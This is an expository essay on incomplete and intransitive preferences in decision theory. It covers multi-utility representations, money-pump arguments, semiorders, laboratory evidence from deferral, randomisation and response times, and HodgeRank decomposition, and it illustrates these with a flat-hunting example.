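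Write $a$ for the legal career, $a^+$ for the same career with the raise, and $b$ for philosophy. Chang's judgments are that neither $a \succ b$ nor $b \succ a$ holds, that $a^+ \succ a$ does, and that $a^+ \succ b$ does not. Now suppose that $a$ and $b$ are tied after all. Then

$$a^+ \succ a \sim b,$$

and by transitivity $a^+ \succ b$, which contradicts the last judgment. So the careers aren't tied, and since neither is better, they have no ranking.

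Raleigh objects that the argument depends on transitivity. Someone who assumes completeness can conclude from the same judgments that $a$ and $b$ are tied and transitivity fails. A third response is to reject the judgments. Donald Regan held that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all of them, and should say only that they are uncertain how the careers compare. The argument doesn't show which response is right. Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity, but he cites an experiment by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter which suggests that a significant majority of ordinary people would violate it in cases like Chang's.

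This objection matters less for fitting a utility function than for a theory of rationality. A function that gives $a$ and $b$ the same number, and $a^+$ a higher number than $a$, also ranks $a^+$ above $b$. So no single function can reproduce Chang's judgments, whether they violate completeness or transitivity. Which axiom they violate still affects what to use instead, because a set of functions can represent an incomplete relation but not an intransitive one.

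The test also doesn't show why the flats aren't tied. A flat-hunter with a hidden ranking might respond to the rent cut in the same way, because they reasonably suspect that the difference between the flats is worth more than 10 euros. The most practical way to check for a hidden ranking is probably to repeat the question after a second viewing or a week's thought, since ignorance and indecision should shrink with time and information. People who agree that Chang's careers have no ranking still disagree about the reason. John Broome has explored the explanation that "better" is vague, so there may be no exact salary at which law becomes the better career. Chang herself thinks the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation in which they are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equal.

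### What a single function leaves out

Aumann asked how much of the theory survives without completeness. Take lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, and a person whose comparisons satisfy transitivity, independence and a mild form of continuity. (If $q$ with any admixture of $p$, however small, is better than $r$, then $r$ isn't better than $q$.) Such a person still has a utility function whose expected value $U$ respects every comparison they make:

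$$p \succ q \;\Rightarrow\; U(p) > U(q), \qquad p \sim q \;\Rightarrow\; U(p) = U(q).$$

In the theorem for complete preferences, the implications also hold in reverse. Here they don't, because $U$ keeps the person's comparisons and adds others. An observer who knows only that $U(p)$ is higher than $U(q)$ therefore can't tell whether the person prefers $p$ or has no ranking of the two. In a 1964 correction, Aumann withdrew another of the paper's theorems as stated and showed that it holds under stronger conditions, such as a stricter form of continuity.

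Suppose someone looking for a flat judges flats in two ways, one when tired of commuting and the other when wanting more light. The functions $u_1$ and $u_2$ each score a flat as a whole from one of these points of view.

| | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat $x$ | 10 | 3 |
| Flat $y$ | 4 | 8 |
| Flat $x$, improved | 11 | 4 |

Together, the functions rank the improved $x$ above $x$, since it scores higher on both. But $x$ and $y$ are unranked, because $x$ scores higher on $u_1$ and $y$ scores higher on $u_2$, and the improved $x$ is still unranked against $y$. Chang's careers follow the same pattern. Flat $x$ would have to gain 5 points on each scale, reaching (15, 8), before it beat $y$, and lose 6 on each, falling to (4, −3), before $y$ beat it. If $x$ and $y$ were tied, the slightest gain or loss on both scales would break the tie.

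Any single function that averages $u_1$ and $u_2$, whatever the weights, gets at least one comparison with $y$ wrong. The plain average gives $x$ 6.5, $y$ 6 and the improved $x$ 7.5. This correctly ranks the improved flat above the original, but it also ranks $x$ above $y$. With a quarter of the weight on $u_1$, $x$ scores 4.75, $y$ 7 and the improved $x$ 5.75, so $y$ ranks above both versions of $x$. With a weight of exactly 5/11 on $u_1$, $x$ and $y$ tie at about 6.18, but the improved $x$ scores one point more and ranks above $y$.

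### A set of functions that keeps the gaps

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that using several functions together solves the problem. If a preference relation over lotteries satisfies the standard axioms apart from completeness, there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions such that

$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \;\geq\; \sum_x q(x)\,u(x) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } \mathcal{U}.$$

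The implication now holds in both directions, so the set of utility functions determines which pairs of lotteries cannot be ranked as well as how the others are ranked. Besides transitivity and independence, the theorem requires that every lottery be at least as good as itself and that weak preferences hold in the limit: if $p_n \succsim q_n$ at every step while $p_n$ approaches $p$ and $q_n$ approaches $q$, then $p \succsim q$. Some stronger continuity conditions cannot be used here because they force every pair to be comparable.

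The proof considers changes from one lottery $q$ to another lottery $p$, where a change is acceptable if $p \succsim q$. Independence implies that acceptability depends only on how much probability each outcome gains or loses, and that scaling the change up or down makes no difference. Independence and transitivity together imply that the sum of two acceptable changes is also acceptable. The acceptable changes therefore form a cone, a region that contains every positive multiple and every sum of its members, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. A closed cone of this kind consists of exactly those changes that score zero or more on every one of a collection of linear tests, and each test measures the change in expected value of some utility function. If the person's preferences are complete, either a change or its reverse is always acceptable, so the cone fills at least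 half the space and one utility function is enough, as von Neumann and Morgenstern found.

The set is not strictly unique, because rescaling any function in it, or adding a weighted average of functions already there, leaves the preference relation the same. For instance, adding the average of $u_1$ and $u_2$ to the flat-hunter's set does not change the preferences it represents, because whenever both functions rank two flats the same way, the average does too.

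Each function can be rescaled separately, so it is meaningless to compare the 6 points by which $u_1$ favours $x$ with the 5 points by which $u_2$ favours $y$. Multiplying $u_2$ by 10 leaves the preferences unchanged, but the supposedly neutral plain average then switches from favouring $x$ to favouring $y$, by 42 to 20. Combining the functions into one requires a common scale that the functions themselves don't provide.

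The original theorem covers outcomes that form a compact metric space, a condition that any finite list meets. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) considers lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes. It shows that the result still holds if the possible outcomes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but can fail if there are too many to number. McCarthy and colleagues restore it in some of those cases with an extra condition. Roughly, there must be a numbered list of comparisons such that every difference in value is at most finitely many times larger than one on the list. Choosing a flat doesn't require this condition, because the list of flats is finite. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) shows that finitely many sure options don't require lotteries either. All the functions that respect a person's comparisons agree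 on exactly those comparisons and what follows from them by transitivity.

### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

Experimenters usually make people pick one of two options, which people will do even if they can't rank them. To find options that a person can't rank, the experimenter has to offer an alternative to picking one, and then show that someone indifferent between the options wouldn't have taken it.

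Ties are common enough to be a serious alternative explanation. In Gerasimou's *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (2021), 138 people could pick as many goods as they liked from each of 50 menus. Most came close to maximising a utility function with at least one real tie, and typically more than three. Someone who couldn't rank two goods might also pick both, but one would then expect their picks to fit a single ranking less well across the 50 menus.

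In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer asked subjects to choose between lotteries and sure amounts, and let them postpone a choice to a later session at a small cost. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for this, because picking either option immediately is just as good and avoids the cost. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete, and that risk aversion was robust to this incompleteness. Paying to wait is evidence against indifference, but the design can't distinguish incomparability from other motives. For example, a person might pay because they expect to know their own mind better later, or because they like to keep their options open.

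Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, ran two experiments with real goods. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could defer at a small cost. When people in the second group did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than those of the first. A model of dominant choice, in which a person picks an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative, explained their choices and deferrals together better than ordinary utility maximisation did. If people deferred only when options were tied, it is not clear why forcing them to choose would make their choices less consistent, since a consistent ranking can include ties. A simpler explanation is that some forced choices are close to guesses. Part of the effect could still come from people deferring difficult choices, including those where they have a ranking but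 struggle to work it out.

A different approach is to let people leave the choice to chance. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) does this in experiments that apply the small-improvement test with money at stake. One of the options is an ambiguous prospect, which pays out with an unknown probability. Suppose a subject lets a random device decide both when the alternative is a 40% chance of the same prize and when it is a 50% chance. The subject can't be indifferent both times, because a 50% chance is better than a 40% chance.

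About half of Cettolin and Riedl's participants made a pattern of choices that no model assuming both completeness and "certainty independence" can explain. Certainty independence is the principle that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome leaves their ranking unchanged. Either assumption could be failing, so they designed a second experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. According to another version of *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, probability weighting, mistakes and intransitive indifference can't account for the pattern.

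Randomising is still ambiguous evidence of incomplete preferences. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) trace it to indifference, incompleteness and hedging, which means choosing a mixture because it seems better than either option alone. Someone who hedges can have complete preferences. Halevy and colleagues therefore worked out which choices are possible under broad classes of complete preferences, and counted only choices outside that range as evidence of incompleteness. Many of the choices that departed from expected utility fell outside it.

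In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti asked subjects to rank gambles, let them say when they couldn't, and paid them according to preferences estimated from their rankings. Subjects who merely enjoyed a coin toss therefore gained nothing by claiming they couldn't rank a pair. A sizeable minority of subjects said they couldn't rank some gambles, though not often. This suggests that complete preferences are a fair approximation for most choices between simple gambles, but a poor one for a smaller number of hard pairs.

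### Does rationality require a complete ranking?

The argument that preferences must be complete because people have to act looks strongest in the economic theory of revealed preference, where preference means choice and a gap in preferences hardly makes sense. Raleigh reports Isaac Levi's reply that the theory assumes completeness and so can't be used to support it.

When people are forced to state a preference, their answers also vary with how the question is asked, as preference reversals show. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) treats such disagreement as a sign that people lack a clear preference. One can keep completeness by counting only choices as evidence of preference, as the psychologist Duncan Luce did, but the resulting utility function then describes behaviour under only one method of asking.

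A person with incomplete preferences still needs some way to decide. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) proposes a two-stage process for societies that have to act on such preferences. They first follow a coherent but incomplete ranking, then use a complete but less coherent one for pairs of options that the first leaves unranked. In the second stage, the flat-hunter could pick the flat whose lowest score is highest, which is $y$, with 4 against 3. But this needs a common scale for $u_1$ and $u_2$, which the preferences themselves don't provide.

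The other main argument is that gaps in a person's preferences expose them to losses. Suppose the flat-hunter has the lease on the improved $x$, at (11, 4), and someone offers $y$, at (4, 8), in exchange. The two are unranked, so the flat-hunter's preferences allow the swap, and they accept. Then someone offers the original $x$, at (10, 3), for $y$. These are unranked too, and the flat-hunter swaps again. After two permissible trades, they have a flat that scores lower than their first on both utility functions.

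Raleigh credits Johan Gustafsson with observing that this shows only that the flat-hunter *may* trade their way into a loss. They could just as well have refused either swap. The corresponding argument against circular preferences is meant to show that a person must make the losing trades, because each one looks like an improvement. So the argument from trades supports completeness less strongly than it supports transitivity.

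The flat-hunter can also avoid the loss by following a policy of a kind that the philosopher Elliott Thornley defends, which is never to accept an option that ranks below one already given up. Having traded away the improved $x$, the flat-hunter refuses the original $x$ and stays in $y$. The policy requires memory and makes decisions depend on history, since a flat-hunter who started out in $y$ could still accept $x$. Some people will find this dependence on past offers odd, but the alternative is to invent a ranking in advance, which seems excessive when a simple rule already prevents the loss. An observer who saw only the refusal of $x$ would wrongly conclude that the flat-hunter prefers $y$ to $x$.

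An even simpler policy is to keep what one has unless the offer is better. It prevents the loss at the first trade, and it may explain some familiar behaviour. Suppose a student can't rank a coffee mug against any sum between \$3 and \$7. Under this policy the student won't sell the mug for less than \$7 or buy it for more than \$3. The difference between these prices follows from the student's incomplete preferences, and neither price is a mistake, though economists usually treat such a difference as a bias. Leonetti mentions work that links incomplete preferences to this attachment to the status quo, and a resulting theory that can also account for preference reversals.

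### A coin toss between two options that are no better

Representing preferences with a set of utility functions keeps the independence axiom, and Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, argues that this causes a problem. He describes a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The consumer can't rank their present holdings, (0, 0), against gaining four apples and losing two oranges, (4, −2), or against the reverse trade, (−2, 4). A coin toss between the two trades yields on average one extra apple and one extra orange, (1, 1), which is clearly better than nothing. If one function counts apples and the other counts oranges, both rank the toss above staying put.

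But the consumer will receive either (4, −2) or (−2, 4), not their average, and prefers neither to what they have now. This is the idea behind Lederman's principle of *negative dominance*, under which a lottery $f$ is better than a lottery $g$ only if some possible outcome of $f$ is better than some possible outcome of $g$. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies it. If preferences are complete and no outcome of $f$ is better than any outcome of $g$, then every outcome of $g$ is at least as good as every outcome of $f$, so $g$ is at least as good as $f$. That reasoning fails for incomplete preferences, because an outcome of $f$ that is not better than an outcome of $g$ may be unranked against it.

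The flats example has the same structure. Suppose the flat-hunter's current flat scores (6, 5). It is unranked against $x$ at (10, 3) and against $y$ at (4, 8), but a coin toss between $x$ and $y$ has expected scores of 7 and 5.5, both higher than the current flat's. According to the set of functions, the flat-hunter should give up their home for the toss, even though neither $x$ nor $y$ ranks above it.

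The averaging assumes that the consumer is neutral about risk and values the fourth apple as much as the first. Lederman shows that the problem remains when those assumptions are relaxed, and also when some trade-offs between apples and oranges are allowed. His main result is that negative dominance conflicts with independence itself if people have gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes and some further plausible conditions hold. He keeps negative dominance, weakens independence, and proves that the resulting theory is consistent. One could instead deny that gaps are symmetrical in this way, and a theory by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti implies that they are not. But it would be strange if a person could be unable to rank a trade of oranges for apples and yet could always rank a trade of apples for oranges.

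Which principle to reject may depend on what the functions represent. Suppose the flat-hunter has a hidden ranking, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two candidates for it. Then the toss is better whichever candidate is correct. If $u_1$ is correct, the toss offers an even chance of gaining 4 points or losing 2, and one of its outcomes really is better than the present flat. Refusing the toss would then be a mistake, and negative dominance seems to fail only because the flat-hunter doesn't know their own ranking. If there is no hidden ranking, the functions only record gaps in the flat-hunter's preferences, and it is harder to see why a higher average on both functions should outweigh the flat-hunter's view of the flats themselves. Lederman's argument is therefore strongest against using sets of functions to represent true incomparability, and has little force against using them to represent ignorance.

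### Values without a common measure

Philosophers often explain incomparability by saying that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. A single utility function has to specify how much security a given amount of freedom is worth, in this choice and every other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this misrepresents people who have never settled the question, and that utility functions at best approximate human preferences. The mistake could do harm in the AI systems they are writing about, which learn what people want, because a system with a single utility function for its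 user would never have a reason to ask about a hard choice.

They cite the experiments of Cettolin and Riedl and of Nielsen and Rigotti in support of the claim. These are good evidence that gaps in preferences exist, but weaker evidence about incommensurable values. The subjects were comparing gambles for money, so only one value was at stake, and they had difficulty weighing risks or unknown probabilities. Gambles for small prizes can't show whether people have more gaps, or more persistent ones, when they compare freedom with security.

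Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several replacements for the single utility function, including functions that give each option a list of scores or a range instead of one number. They also propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines the evaluations as far as they can, and acts on a ranking that may still have gaps. A set of utility functions can represent the outcome of the second step, but not the reasons behind it. For example, two people may both be unable to rank the countries, one because freedom and security seem incomparable to them and the other because they have never had to think about it. The same set of functions could describe both people, although only the second is likely to be able to rank the countries after a long conversation.

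They concede that a single function has the advantage of being compact. A list of someone's comparisons would keep every gap, but it would be enormous and give little guidance about options that aren't on it. How much the gaps matter depends on the decision. If the flat-hunter only wants to cut a hundred flats to a shortlist, any weighting that gives some weight to both $u_1$ and $u_2$ can be used to discard flats that are worse on both counts. If $x$ and $y$ are the last two left, the weighting the modeller chose determines which one is chosen.

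## Transitivity and preferences that run in circles

A set of utility functions can leave a pair of flats unranked, but it cannot represent the preferences of someone who ranks every pair and whose rankings run in a circle. Suppose a flat-hunter compares three flats on rent, light and commute, and prefers whichever of two flats is better on at least two of these.

| | Rent | Light | Journey |
|---|---|---|---|
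| Flat A | best | middle | worst |
| Flat B | middle | worst | best |
| Flat C | worst | best | middle |

A beats B on rent and light, B beats C on rent and journey, and C beats A on light and journey. A utility function would have to satisfy

$$u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),$$

which makes $u(A)$ greater than itself. Using several functions doesn't help. None of them may rank A below B, B below C or C below A, so each function has to give all three flats the same number, and then no function ranks any flat higher.

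The flat-hunter's rule is still perfectly definite. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) compares such cycles with the rules of rock-paper-scissors, which contradict nothing unless one also assumes that "beats" is transitive. A function of pairs can describe them. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use a representation that Shafer studied in 1974, in which $v(x,y)$ measures how strongly a person prefers $x$ to $y$, with $v(y,x) = -v(x,y)$. A utility function is the special case

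$$v(x,y) = u(x) - u(y).$$

In that case the strengths around any loop add up to zero, since the rises and falls in utility cancel out. If the flat-hunter prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 2 and C to A by 1, the strengths add up to 6.

### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that a trader could exploit them. Suppose the flat-hunter holds the lease on A. The trader offers C in exchange for A and 10 euros, then B for C and another 10 euros, then A for B and 10 euros more. The flat-hunter prefers each new flat to the old one and accepts every time, ending up back in A and 30 euros poorer. The argument needs six premises:

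1. The person strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
2. They would still prefer the better flat of each pair after paying a small fee for it.
3. They accept any exchange that gives them something they prefer to what they hold.
4. Their preferences stay the same throughout.
5. A trader is able to make the three offers in order.
6. It is irrational to end up with A and 30 euros less when one could have kept A for nothing.

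Premises 1 to 5 imply the loss, and premise 6 is that the loss is irrational. People who use the argument conclude that nobody should have the preferences in premise 1, but premise 3 might be the false one. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, agrees that it is irrational to be a money pump, but he finds it hard to imagine that a sensible person who understands the game would play it, whatever their preferences.

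A person who looks ahead can stop the money pump. Suppose the trader leaves for good after any refusal. The flat-hunter knows that if they hold B, they will swap it for A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave them with A. They prefer C to A, so they will keep C. They accept the first offer and refuse the second, paying 10 euros for a flat they prefer to the one they started with.

Defenders of the argument can reply by imagining a more persistent trader, who visits three times whatever happens and always offers the flat that the flat-hunter prefers to their current one. The flat-hunter will accept on the last visit because no more offers follow. If they hold C on the second visit, accepting leads to A and refusing leads to B, so they accept. If they still hold A on the second visit, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, so they also accept. The first offer is therefore a choice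 between ending in A and ending in B. They prefer A, so they accept all three offers and lose the 30 euros, even though they foresee the loss.

They could still escape by deciding at the start to refuse every swap, or by never accepting a flat that ranks below one they have given up. The second policy only rules out swaps that someone with gaps in their preferences had no particular wish to make, whereas someone with a cycle has to turn down a flat they prefer to their own. So the money pump seems to show that cyclic preferences require unusual self-control, not that everyone who has them will be ruined.

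A cycle also makes it hard to choose when all three flats are available, since the flat-hunter prefers some other flat to each one. Fishburn replies that a person can also consider lotteries over the options. If strengths of preference are averaged over a lottery's outcomes, as in his own theory, the flat-hunter prefers no flat to a lottery that gives A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. Compared with A, for example, the lottery has a 1/2 chance of being better by 1 and a 1/6 chance of being worse by 3, which averages to zero. After the draw, however, the flat-hunter has one flat and still prefers another.

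### Differences too small to notice

Transitivity can also fail without a cycle. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce described someone who likes coffee without sugar but can't taste a single extra grain. They are indifferent between any cup and the same cup with one more grain, yet they prefer an unsweetened cup to a very sweet one. Indifference isn't transitive for this person, although strict preference is.

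A utility function with a threshold describes the coffee drinker well:

$$x \succ y \iff u(x) > u(y) + \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the just-noticeable difference, the largest gap in utility that the person fails to notice. If $u$ falls by 1 with each grain and $\delta$ is 50, the drinker is indifferent between 0 and 40 grains and between 40 and 80, but prefers 0 to 80. The drinker strictly prefers one cup to another only if its utility is more than 50 higher, so strict preferences can't form a cycle. A trader can't charge for swaps between cups that taste the same, but could still get the drinker from 0 grains to 80 by way of 40, because the drinker has no objection to either swap.

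Luce called this kind of ordering a semiorder. In a semiorder, if $x \succ a$ and $y \succ b$, then $x \succ b$ or $y \succ a$. This condition makes it possible to tell unnoticed differences from other failures to rank. Fishburn gives an example that violates it, in which a planning board member thinks \$200,000 is the right budget for a playground. The member prefers \$191,000 to \$190,000, and \$205,000 to \$206,000, but has no preference between \$191,000 and \$206,000, or between \$190,000 and \$205,000. The member can evidently notice a difference of \$1,000, but finds it hard to compare a budget that is too small with one that is too large. This difficulty is closer to a gap in their preferences than to a limit on their senses.

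For a semiorder, the modeller can keep a single utility function and add the threshold. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) includes a just-noticeable-difference model among nine ways of learning from people's comparisons. A strict cycle requires a more drastic change to the model, so it matters whether people really have cyclic preferences.

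### Cycles in people's choices

In the early 1950s, Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students had preferences that ran in a circle, all in the same direction. May observed that this happens if people, like the flat-hunter, choose whichever option is better in two respects out of three.

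Amos Tversky reported cycles among gambles in 1969. His five gambles, which Fishburn lists, offered prizes from \$5.00 down to \$4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24. Some people preferred the larger prize whenever they compared neighbouring gambles, but preferred the \$4.00 gamble to the \$5.00 one. It is easy to disregard a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning, but not a difference of 4/24. Ignoring small differences in one attribute can therefore produce a strict cycle when another attribute decides the close comparisons, unlike in Luce's coffee example.

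Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 and argued that it was compatible with transitive preferences and some noise. People often answer the same question differently when they see it again, so a single circle of choices may be due to chance.

The logistic model is a common way to represent such noise. It gives the probability that a person chooses $x$ over $y$ as

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x) - u(y))}}.$$

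The probability of choosing $x$ is 1/2 when the two options have equal utility, and it approaches 1 as $x$'s utility advantage grows. The formula follows from adding a random error to each utility and assuming the person chooses the option with the higher total. Benavoli and Azzimonti explain that Gumbel errors lead to the logistic model and normal errors lead to the similar probit model. The size of the errors sets the unit of utility, so a person who chooses more erratically has utilities that are closer together.

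Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the person picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. If they face each pair once, they have about a 13% chance of choosing in a circle, even though their utilities are transitive. If they face each pair many times, they will almost certainly pick the option with the higher utility more often in every pair.

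In the logistic model, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C, so circles in the two directions are equally likely, whatever the utilities. If May's students had chosen according to this model, each with their own utilities, the chance that the other 16 circles would all run the same way as the first would have been 1 in 2^16, or 1 in 65,536. Logistic noise alone is therefore a poor explanation of May's result.

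### Preferences that vary between occasions

Apparent cycles can come from changing preferences as well as from noise. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that a person's preferences may vary over time but be transitive at every moment. Suppose someone's ranking is A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest of the time. They choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Their majority choices form a cycle, although their preferences are never cyclic.

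This violates weak stochastic transitivity, the usual test in earlier experiments. The test requires that a person who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Regenwetter and his colleagues proposed the triangle inequality instead:

$$1 \le P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2.$$

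On any one occasion, a person with a strict transitive ranking agrees with one or two of these three comparisons, so the average number of agreements across occasions must lie between 1 and 2. The person with three rotating rankings averages exactly 2 and passes this test, while someone with a fixed cycle averages 3 and fails.

The two-out-of-three rule seems a more natural explanation for the one-sided result among May's students than changing preferences, because the students would have had to change their minds about marriage within a short questionnaire. Changing preferences could still account for the result. If each student's ranking had rotated in this way from one question to the next, cycles in one direction would have been eight times as common as cycles in the other.

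Failing the triangle inequality doesn't prove that someone has cyclic preferences either. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a person who always ranks A above B above C but makes mistakes, 5% of the time when comparing A with B or B with C, and 25% of the time when comparing A with C. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are then 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which add up to 2.15 and exceed the upper limit of 2. So choice frequencies can't show whether preferences are cyclic without assumptions about the noise.

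### Using response times to tell cycles from noise

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues get round this by also using how long people take to choose. Since people are slower and less consistent in close calls, someone who really prefers $x$ to $y$ should tend to be slow when they choose $y$. The researchers check whether, for every possible deadline, the person chose $x$ at least as often as $y$ among the decisions made before it. If so, and if they chose $x$ more often for at least one deadline, any model in which noise averages to zero and stronger preferences produce faster choices must give them a strict preference for $x$.

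Timing helps in the case of the person with rotating rankings, who ranks A just above B two-thirds of the time and B two places above A the rest of the time. If the places are evenly spaced, they choose B faster than they choose A, so the test doesn't detect a preference for A. More generally, the average of several utility functions is itself a utility function, so a mixture of transitive rankings can produce cyclic majorities but not cyclic average preference strengths.

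Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the other, 30 people made 200 choices each while lying in a brain scanner. In the scanner experiment, participant 26 made choices that formed a cycle, with majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the response times didn't confirm the last preference, so the cycle might be noise. For participant 27, the response times confirmed all three preferences in a cycle. This participant chose a 41% chance of \$400 over a 38% chance of \$425 65% of the time, the 38% chance of \$425 over a 35% chance of \$450 90% of the time, and the 35% chance of \$450 over the 41% chance of \$400 60% of the time.

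Among the possible cycles for which the test could determine every preference, the median participant's preferences were actually cyclic in 19.69% of cases in the larger experiment and 9.09% in the smaller one. The most common pattern was like participant 27's. People accepted a series of small trade-offs between prize and probability, but preferred the first option to the last when they compared the two directly.

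Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence that nontransitive preferences exist. It is the strongest evidence of the studies discussed here because it doesn't depend on a particular model of noise, but it still calls for caution. Their theorem applies to the exact distribution of response times, while the scanner experiment had only 20 choices per pair. If someone chose one gamble 60% of the time, only eight choices remain from which to estimate how slowly they pick the other. The test also determined every preference in only about 21% of possible cycles in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller. Both experiments used gambles selected to study violations of transitivity, so the rates are weak evidence of how often people have cycles when they choose flats or dinners.

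It is even easier to mistake transitive preferences for cycles when the data come from many people. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, analyses an experiment with snacks in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. In the logistic model, the last figure should be higher than the other two. But the figures also fit a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking:

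| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

Differences between people explained the data well in both of the experiments that Si tested, but they can't explain every possible pattern of choices. If everyone has a fixed ranking, and people choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, then at least 80% of them must prefer A to C. If only 60% chose A over C, that would suggest another cause, such as a comparison that people find difficult.

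People often confuse a group's preferences with those of its members. The essay *Humans don't generally have utility functions* cited a cycle in the majority preferences of American voters as evidence about individuals, until a commenter pointed out that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's preferences are transitive.

The same problem affects preference reversals between choices and prices. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) calculates which combinations of choices and valuations could come from people with stable preferences who make noisy decisions. Under the weakest assumptions about how people and their noise differ, these combinations cover much of the possible range, so a reversal in pooled data needn't mean that anyone's preferences run in a circle. Some experiments, however, gave results outside the calculated range. Indices that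 score a whole set of choices don't isolate cycles either, even when they show large losses. For example, *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) estimates that Danish households waste roughly half of their day-to-day budgets.

### Splitting comparisons into a utility part and a cyclic part

A modeller who needs a utility function for someone with a cycle has to give up some of what that person said. The method known as HodgeRank, from Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, spreads the loss over all the comparisons. It chooses the utilities whose differences come closest to the stated strengths, by minimising

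$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \bigl(u(x) - u(y) - v(x,y)\bigr)^2.$$

Armstrong uses a least-squares fit of this kind to combine partial preferences. If the person has compared every pair and each comparison counts equally, the solution is simple. The utility of an option is the sum of its winning margins, counting losses as negative, divided by the number of options. In the flat-hunter's cycle, A wins by 3 and loses by 1, B loses by 3 and wins by 2, and C loses by 2 and wins by 1:

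$$u(A) = \tfrac{3-1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad u(B) = \tfrac{-3+2}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad u(C) = \tfrac{-2+1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A comes out 1 above B, and B ties with C. Subtracting these differences from the stated strengths leaves a cyclic part.

| Comparison | Stated strength | Utility part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |
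| Sum of squares | 14 | 2 | 12 |

In the cyclic part, each flat is preferred to the next by the same amount, so it gives no reason to rank any of them higher overall. The squares of the two parts add up to the total because the parts are at right angles. HodgeRank discards the cyclic part, which carries 12 of the 14 units here. This removes the preference for B over C and reverses the preference for C over A. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and here it is too large for the ranking to be trusted.

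However, a large cyclic part doesn't always mean that someone's preferences are intransitive. If the flat-hunter had preferred A to C by 1, instead of C to A, the ranking would be transitive. But the margins of 3 and 2 would imply that A beats C by 5, not 1, so the cyclic part would account for about 5.3 of the 14 units. HodgeRank tests whether strengths add up, which is a stricter requirement than transitivity and makes sense only if the numbers measure strength on a common scale.

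Jiang and colleagues also divide the cyclic part into local and global inconsistencies. Local inconsistencies appear among three options that a person has compared with each other, while global ones appear only around longer loops that can't be split into triangles because some comparisons are missing. If nearly all the inconsistency is local, a coarse ranking may be reliable even though a fine one isn't. In their example, a group of gourmets might disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but agree almost unanimously that the delicacies are better than the fast food.

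### Reversing the weakest comparison

Another approach is to keep as many comparisons as possible and reverse the rest. Reversing any one comparison is enough to break a cycle of three, so the choice depends on their strengths. The flat-hunter's weakest preference is for C over A, with a strength of 1, and reversing it gives the ranking A, B, C. This keeps the other two comparisons, including the preference for B over C that least squares erased, but it discards the margins because the result is only an order.

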